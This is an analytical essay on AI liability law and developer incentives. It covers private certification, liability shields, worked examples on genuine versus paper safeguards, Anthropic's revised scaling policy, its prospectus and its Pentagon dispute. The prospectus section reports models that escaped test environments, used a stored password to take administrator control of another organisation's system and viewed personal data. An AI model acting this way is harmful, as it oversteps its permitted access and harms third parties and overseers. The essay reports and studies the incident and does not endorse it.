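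A safeguard that exists only on paper would be more likely to be caught in the EU than in California, because the AI Office can examine the model itself as well as the framework. But the developer still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, and the office needs enough skilled staff to challenge it.

None of this shields a developer from an injured person's claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

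### Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving developers a real shield against injury claims. The government would authorise several private bodies to oversee AI companies, and a developer could choose to join one. The body would check that the developer met a "heightened standard of care". In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse its models. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi.)

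Ball wants these bodies to examine whole companies, including their internal procedures, because developers update individual models almost every week. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks a centralised regulator would adapt too slowly.

In the hospital case, Ball's scheme would probably end the patient's claim against a certified developer, because a criminal misused the model. It would not help OpenAI with the Hugging Face attack, which involved no misuse by a customer. California's deception claim would also survive, because the scheme does not change consumer protection law.

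The difficult cases are those where people disagree about what counts as misuse. OpenAI says that Adam Raine broke its rules by using ChatGPT for self-harm. A jury can now weigh that argument against how foreseeable it was that a distressed teenager would break the rules. If a statute defined misuse as any breach of the terms of use, the same argument could defeat the whole case, and a developer could expand its own protection from liability by adding to its terms. A legislature that adopted Ball's scheme would have to write its own definition of misuse.

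The private body would decide whether a safeguard that existed only on paper passed, and developers would choose which body to join. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes measures against it. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The government would need to be able to spot a lenient certifier before a disaster happened.

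California has tried part of this idea. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have given certified developers a defence in injury suits. The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and a companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention a liability shield. OpenAI supported both measures, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

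### Marchant's proposal

In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) proposes a more modest scheme for self-driving cars. A manufacturer that conformed to private safety standards would be partly protected from liability, and a plaintiff could cite a failure to conform as partial evidence of carelessness. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees include engineers, academics and officials, would write the standards. Marchant, a law professor who chairs a committee writing a standard on how organisations govern AI, thinks this would encourage firms to adopt standards and give juries a benchmark for a technology they find hard to judge.

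Most American courts already let both sides use standards as evidence, so the proposal would have judges give that evidence more predictable weight. Pennsylvania would need a bigger change because its courts keep such evidence from juries in strict liability cases.

Marchant prefers private standards partly because federal car safety rules must rely on objective, repeatable tests, while self-driving cars get into trouble in situations that nobody anticipated. ISO 21448, a private standard, addresses dangers that arise even when every component is working. AI developers have a similar problem. A test built on a fixed list of self-harm prompts is easy to run and pass, but it may reveal nothing about how a model responds in the fifth hour of a conversation.

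Under this scheme, the plaintiff's experts would examine whether the firm had conformed to the standard, and the jury would decide. The experts would have a strong motive to expose safeguards that existed only on paper, but only after somebody had been hurt. The standard itself might also be weak. Marchant quotes a plaintiffs' lawyer who complained in 1965 that standards "represent a compromise between the safe and unsafe practice", and acknowledges that some products have no standard, others have several inconsistent ones, and some standards are out of date.

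### The bill Anthropic circulated

A federal law could displace some of these experiments. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ball's certifiers, by contrast, would need government authorisation. Without licensing, an evaluator could not lose its licence for approving a poor safeguard, so a developer that wanted an easy review would be more likely to find one.

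The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. If the new wording displaced only state safety statutes, the families' lawsuits could continue. If it also displaced negligence and product claims, developers would gain protection from those claims without having to follow any standard.

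### Certainty, and what it costs

The best argument for a shield is that a developer can't predict what a jury will call reasonable. Two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter. A developer that knows which precautions will protect it can budget for them, and a small company can follow a published standard without a large legal team. A shield may also lead firms to adopt safeguards when they would otherwise do very little. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation requirements helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability.

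They also suggest certifying AI developers on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, and using the cap to encourage firms to adopt rigorous standards. They point out that a cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do. Victims bear any loss above the cap unless the government pays.

The objection is that a shield removes the reason to do more than the standard requires. In the earlier example, a $2 million filter prevented $3 million of expected damage. A developer that has to pay for the damage will install the filter, but one with a complete shield saves $2 million by leaving it out, unless the standard requires it, and other people bear the expected loss. Similarly, if a statute had protected every tug that met the trade's standards in 1928, the owner in T. J. Hooper would not have been liable for failing to equip its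 tugs with radios.

The problem gets worse when the technology changes quickly. Ohio gives companies a year to adjust after one of its listed frameworks changes, which may be tolerable for data security. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months, making it available to many more people. A filter that was adequate when the committee met could be useless by the time the next version of the standard takes effect.

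A partial shield avoids much of this. Connecticut's approach would give an AI developer certainty about punitive damages, which worry firms most because juries can make them so large. The developer would still have to pay for harm that better precautions would have prevented. A legislature could also create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the plaintiff could defeat by proving that the developer knew the standard missed the danger. Riegel, whose pyjama fabric passed a flammability test that newspaper could also pass, would have lost its protection under that rule.

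## Whether the law rewards working safeguards or paper ones

A presumption of reasonable care helps only if courts can tell a working safeguard, which lowers risk in practice, from a paper safeguard, which exists in documents and changes little. Courts will sometimes get this wrong. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how often they can err before a developer that cares only about money is better off with paper safeguards.

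### Three choices for one developer

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. The developer could do nothing, or it could spend $20 million on a working safeguard, such as round-the-clock monitoring with enough staff, which would cut the chance to 4 per cent. It could also spend $2 million on a paper safeguard, such as a well-written monitoring policy but not the staff to carry it out, which would leave the chance at 10 per cent.

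If the harm occurs, a court holds the developer liable 60 per cent of the time if the developer did nothing, and 20 per cent of the time if it had the working safeguard. The figure is also 20 per cent if the developer had only a paper policy and the court takes it at face value. But it rises to 90 per cent if the plaintiff's lawyers show that the policy existed only on paper, perhaps by getting the staffing records. The chance that they show this is q.

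The developer's expected cost is its spending on the safeguard plus

chance of harm × chance of liability × $1 billion.

The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The last column adds the spending to all the expected harm, whoever pays for it.

| Choice | Spending | Chance of harm | Chance of liability | Developer's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 60% | 60 | 100 |
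| Working safeguard | 20 | 4% | 20% | 28 | 60 |
| Paper safeguard | 2 | 10% | 20%, or 90% if exposed | 22 + 70q | 102 |

With the paper safeguard, the developer spends $2 million and expects to pay $20 million in damages if nobody exposes the policy. Exposure raises the chance of liability by 70 percentage points, which adds $70 million to expected damages. If q is the probability of exposure, paper is the cheapest choice when 22 + 70q is less than 28, or when q is below about 9 per cent.

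On these numbers, courts don't have to be very good at spotting paper safeguards. If they expose one in ten, the developer should buy a working one. A higher price would raise the threshold. If the working safeguard cost $30 million instead of $20 million, paper would be cheapest up to a q of about 23 per cent. Punitive damages would lower the threshold, to about 4 per cent if juries doubled the award against a developer caught with a paper policy.

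Nobody has measured q. It could easily be low, since Edelman's study of employment cases found judges crediting employers' policies without asking whether they were adequate. Plaintiffs suing AI developers can ask for better records, such as dated alerts, but they usually get them only if the case reaches discovery.

### Writing the rule down

Suppose the developer buys the working safeguard and also publishes a strict rule that staff will read every alert within an hour. Staff nearly always meet the deadline, but the harm follows an alert they read after 90 minutes. If the broken rule raises the chance of liability to 80 per cent, the developer's expected damages rise from $8 million to $32 million, and its total cost from $28 million to $52 million.

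That is still better than doing nothing. But the developer would save $24 million by running the same monitoring without writing the rule down. The paper safeguard also becomes much more attractive, because it now costs less than the published rule unless q is above about 43 per cent.

An unwritten rule probably won't work as well, if only because new staff can't read it. Suppose it cuts the chance of harm to 7 per cent instead of 4. The developer then saves $18 million, because its expected cost is $34 million instead of $52 million. But the expected harm rises by $30 million, which raises the total expected cost to everyone from $60 million to $90 million.

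Eighty per cent is pessimistic, because a broken internal rule is usually just one piece of evidence, and a jury might also be impressed by how often staff met the deadline. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose the developer in the table has only $250 million. If it causes $1 billion of harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Its expected cost is now $15 million if it does nothing, $22 million with the working safeguard and $(7 + 17.5q) million with the paper safeguard.

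The working safeguard is never the cheapest choice, whatever q is. Exposing more paper safeguards doesn't change this, because once q passes about 46 per cent, the developer's cheapest option is to do nothing. The developer would need about $385 million before working monitoring cost it less than doing nothing.

The largest developers have far more than that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. A company that rich will buy a $20 million safeguard against almost any serious danger. But if a catastrophe caused $524 billion of damage, Anthropic could pay only a quarter of it, so liability would give it too little reason to accept a very expensive precaution, such as a year's delay.

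Insurance could in principle fill the gap, and an insurer would want to inspect the safeguards first. But in the prospectus for its public share offering, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. For harms on that scale, the law has to rely mainly on rules that apply before release.

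### What the calculation leaves out

The developer in this example cares only about damages. Real developers also worry about losing customers and staff, and their executives may not want to hurt anyone. A government can sue over a deceptive safety statement before any harm occurs, which makes a paper safeguard riskier than the table suggests. The example also omits legal fees, settlements, and the plaintiff's difficulty proving causation.

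The calculation also assumes that the developer knows whether its safeguard works or exists only on paper. Often the developer won't know, and it can only find out by testing the safeguard. A self-harm filter that fails in long conversations, like the one in the earlier example, only partly works, but the engineers who built it may sincerely believe in it.

Testing affects q, which the calculation treats as fixed. A developer can make exposure less likely by keeping fewer records or not running the test, which is Ramakrishnan's worry about safety research. It can also make exposure more likely by inviting auditors or protecting employees who complain. A developer with a working safeguard has some reason to do this, because exposure helps courts and customers distinguish it from a competitor whose safeguard exists only in a handbook.

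### Care under an uncertain standard

The chances of liability in the table are also less predictable in real life. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), the lawyer Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee found that when a firm can't tell how much care a court will demand, it may take too little care or too much. A careless firm may escape liability, so it doesn't expect to pay for all the harm it causes, and this encourages too little care. But taking more care also lowers a firm's chance of being held liable, and this benefit, added to that of preventing harm, can encourage too much care.

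Suppose our developer has bought the working safeguard and is considering an outside audit for $6 million. The audit would cut the chance of harm from 4 per cent to 3.5 per cent, preventing $5 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth the money. But if it would also impress juries enough to cut the chance of liability from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the developer's expected damages would fall from $8 million to $1.75 million, so the developer would buy it.

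If juries were so erratic that the audit made no difference to their verdicts, the developer would save only $1 million in expected damages. It would then turn down the audit, which would cost $2 million but prevent $5 million of harm.

Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much verdicts vary. If they cluster around a sensible standard, a little extra care greatly reduces a firm's risk of being found liable, so firms tend to take too much. Firms tend to take too little care when verdicts vary widely, because extra care then changes the odds very little. Courts have decided hardly anything about AI developers' safeguards, so for now the theory predicts too little care. More rulings should help, even if some are wrong, as long as developers can tell roughly how much care courts require.

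Craswell and Calfee assumed that a firm lowers its chance of being blamed by taking more care. A paper safeguard lets a firm lower that chance without taking more care. Clearer standards help only if they concern what a safeguard achieves. A clear rule that every developer must have a 60-page policy, for example, would make paper safeguards more attractive.

### The cost of being different

*Torts and Innovation* (2008), by the law professors Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, argued that courts' reliance on custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidises firms that copy existing technology. When something goes wrong, a firm that did what its competitors do can cite their practice in its defence, while a firm that tried something new and better can't.

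Suppose our developer's working safeguard is a filter that checks a model's answers, and every other AI developer uses one too. Its researchers then invent a monitor that checks the model's internal activity instead. The monitor also costs $20 million, but it cuts the chance of harm to 3 per cent. If the harm occurs anyway, the plaintiff's expert tells the jury that the developer abandoned the industry's standard precaution for an experiment. If this makes the chance of liability 50 per cent, the developer's expected cost is $35 million with the monitor, against $28 million with the filter. The developer therefore keeps the filter, and the expected harm is $10 million higher than it would be with the monitor.

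Judge Learned Hand's tugboat opinion is a partial answer, because it lets a court find that an industry's customary precautions were inadequate. But it helps someone suing a firm for lagging much more than it helps a firm that moved ahead of custom and had bad luck. A developer could also run the new monitor alongside the old filter. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend this, but it costs more, and a small company may not be able to afford both.

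The argument will matter more for AI in a few years than it does now. Developers' customs are new and change quickly, so a developer who tries something different today seldom departs from a well-settled practice. Once a statute or official standard rewards one kind of filter, developers could face a considerable penalty for trying another.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Developers' actual conduct is harder to interpret than a table of invented numbers. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple also signed in July 2024.

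In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, each quoting the original text. For the commitment on dangerous-capability testing, for example, they asked whether the company had tested its models internally, whether it had used outside testers, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. A company got a point for an indicator if documents published by the companies by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

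The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

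The study measures disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have acted on its commitments. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. A company with excellent security might say very little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment on weights may hardly have applied to them. A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, which it could do even if its safeguards existed only on paper.

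For the same reason, the study is better evidence about q than about safety. The companies had made public promises to the American government, but a year later an outsider who read everything they had published often couldn't tell whether they had kept those promises. The White House had not set up a way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments say what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report what they did, including what they changed because of the commitment.

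The law does little to explain these scores. Breaking a commitment carried no penalty, and although consumer protection law can punish a false claim of compliance, that gives companies at most a reason to claim less. Reputation is a better explanation, because the companies under the closest public scrutiny disclosed the most. But those companies also have more staff to write reports and more powerful models to report on. Nobody knows what any of them would have done without the commitments, so the study can't separate these explanations or show that the commitments changed anything.

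### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test, because the company has explained its changes at length. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require, called AI Safety Levels. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready.

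Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the original text of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

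Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic committed to keeping its existing protections whatever its competitors did. More demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "no hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months.

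Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world would be no safer. The second was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. This is much the same problem as with the published one-hour rule, except that here Anthropic had imposed the penalty for writing a strict rule on itself.

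Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that its new promises therefore deserve less trust. Writing for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund share some of these concerns. They point out that a pause would have credibly warned the rest of the world, while a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified deployment would not have the same effect. Other developers copied Anthropic's framework and could now copy its retreat. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review of a redacted report only in narrow circumstances.

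They still ended with a more favourable view than they started with. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the footnote, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last option was the most honest, and that the Risk Reports are a real gain because they cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic went ahead. This seems right about honesty in 2026, but it is a weaker defence of the years when readers relied on a promise whose exception was in a footnote.

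### Did the law cause the change?

The timing is consistent with a legal explanation. SB 53 began penalising large developers for not following their own frameworks in January 2026, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared the next month. A lawyer would want to remove a promise to pause from any document that the attorney general could enforce. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. But its web page on voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, covers both documents under one heading, so an ordinary reader may not notice the difference.

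Other facts make it less likely that the law led Anthropic to weaken its voluntary policy. SB 53's maximum penalty is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. And if the separate framework already contained the legally binding promises, Anthropic had less need to weaken the voluntary policy, although deception law would still apply to that policy.

The Risk Reports are the best evidence against a legal motive. In them, Anthropic will explain why it released models despite the risks it had identified. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages could hardly ask for a better exhibit than a signed explanation of why the company proceeded when it thought the danger was too high. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would not volunteer to write one. (It is not entirely volunteering, since Williams and Freund note that SB 53 and the European code of practice require broadly similar information, but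 a confidential report to a regulator is much harder for a plaintiff to get.)

Competition is therefore the most likely explanation for dropping the promise. Anthropic gives this explanation itself, and it is unflattering for a company that presents itself as the careful one. Still, nobody outside the company can rule out that legal advice influenced the wording or the date. The drafts and comments would show whether it did, and a court may order Anthropic to produce them.

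Anthropic has still paused since it stopped promising to. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus disclosed that it had held off for more than a month on the first stage of training its next frontier model. In November, Anthropic announced the delay of at least six weeks described earlier. A developer that wanted the benefits of a working safeguard without the legal exposure of a published rule would behave this way, but so would one that cared about safety and had concluded that fixed promises were a mistake.

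The reason for the delay disclosed in the prospectus is also ambiguous. Anthropic used the time to strengthen its protections against theft of model weights and intellectual property. Those protect the public from criminals who might misuse a stolen model, and the company's most valuable asset from its competitors.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

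A prospectus is a poor guide to what a company believes. If Anthropic left out an important risk and the share price fell, investors could sue, so its lawyers had good reason to include anything that might go wrong. The length of the list could reflect unusual concern about Anthropic's products or about shareholder lawsuits.

Anthropic expects the kinds of claims that plaintiffs have brought against other chatbot companies. Almazora reports that Anthropic listed product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure-to-warn claims over its models' outputs, its autonomous agents and customers' use of them. The company also said that courts had not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much it has to pay.

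Some of the candour could expose Anthropic to liability. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This protects Anthropic against investors who later claim they weren't warned. But someone injured by a model could cite it to a jury as proof that the company knew its safeguards might be falling behind and released the model anyway. Anthropic would answer that a general warning doesn't show it knew about a particular defect, which is a good answer unless the plaintiff finds an internal report about that defect.

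The prospectus also contains much more specific evidence. Almazora says it described four models that got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems because a mistake had left the environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed somebody's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models tried to evade oversight. It has since suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. The owner of that system now has a detailed account of the incident from Anthropic, the likely defendant.

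The risks that Anthropic links to its safety positions come mainly from politicians. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic thought it might face enforcement that similar competitors would escape, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

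That last statement is some evidence of conviction, because the company was telling prospective investors that it would continue doing something that might cost them money. The founders' letter, quoted by Ortutay, calls Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", but this is weaker evidence because it is also good marketing to customers and employees who want a careful AI company.

Mowshowitz is more critical of the prospectus. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company will look as normal as possible to investors. He also thinks it shows that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The six-week delay announced a month later is weak evidence against the last point, because a serious attempt to slow AI development would require a much longer one. He may well be right about the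 tone. Mills similarly argues that shareholders will press Anthropic for better models than its competitors have. If that pressure grows, the company's conduct over the next few years will be better evidence of its motives than the prospectus is.

### The Pentagon and Claude's limits

The political risk was real by then. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. In February 2026, according to Nolan, President Trump announced that he was ordering the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of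 its contractors' work for it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and she permanently barred the government from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from federal work (CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She also found that the government had failed to show that Anthropic was a threat to national security (TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*).

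A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The case centered on a 2018 statute that lets an agency exclude technology if somebody might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, for example to disrupt how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's decision in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

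Katsas rejected the free speech argument. In his view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulating AI. If both courts are right on their own facts, the government may not punish a developer for arguing that AI needs limits, but it may exclude one for insisting on those limits in a contract.

The majority was reasonably concerned that an army can't depend on software that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation, whatever the reason. Treating openly stated limits like sabotage is harder to justify. The statute also requires the agency to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Ending the contract would seem to be one, although that alone would not keep Claude out of systems that contractors run for the Pentagon. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*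 (2026), calls the decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

Here the law penalised a safeguard partly because it worked. If Anthropic had only published a policy against certain uses and left Claude able to carry them out, Claude would not have refused government users' requests, and the Pentagon would have had less evidence against the company in court. Anthropic might still have lost the contract over its terms, since the dispute began when it refused to change them.

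Legal incentives don't explain why Anthropic held out. No law required it to insist on these limits, and the government punished it for doing so. Competition also gave it a reason to give in, because the Pentagon could buy from other developers. The contract was worth ten times as much as the working safeguard in our invented example, and the exclusion threatened other business too. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, with customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protection in their contracts.

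Conviction therefore explains this decision better than it explains any of Anthropic's others. Reputation may still have been a motive, because a company can lose favour with one audience while gaining it with another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, and skilled researchers are among the people an AI company most wants to impress. Anthropic may also have expected the government to give way, in which case the decision may have looked much less damaging in February than it does in October.

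On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the panel's decision stands, a developer that wants military contracts will have a reason to put its limits in a policy document, where it can waive them for a customer, rather than in the model.
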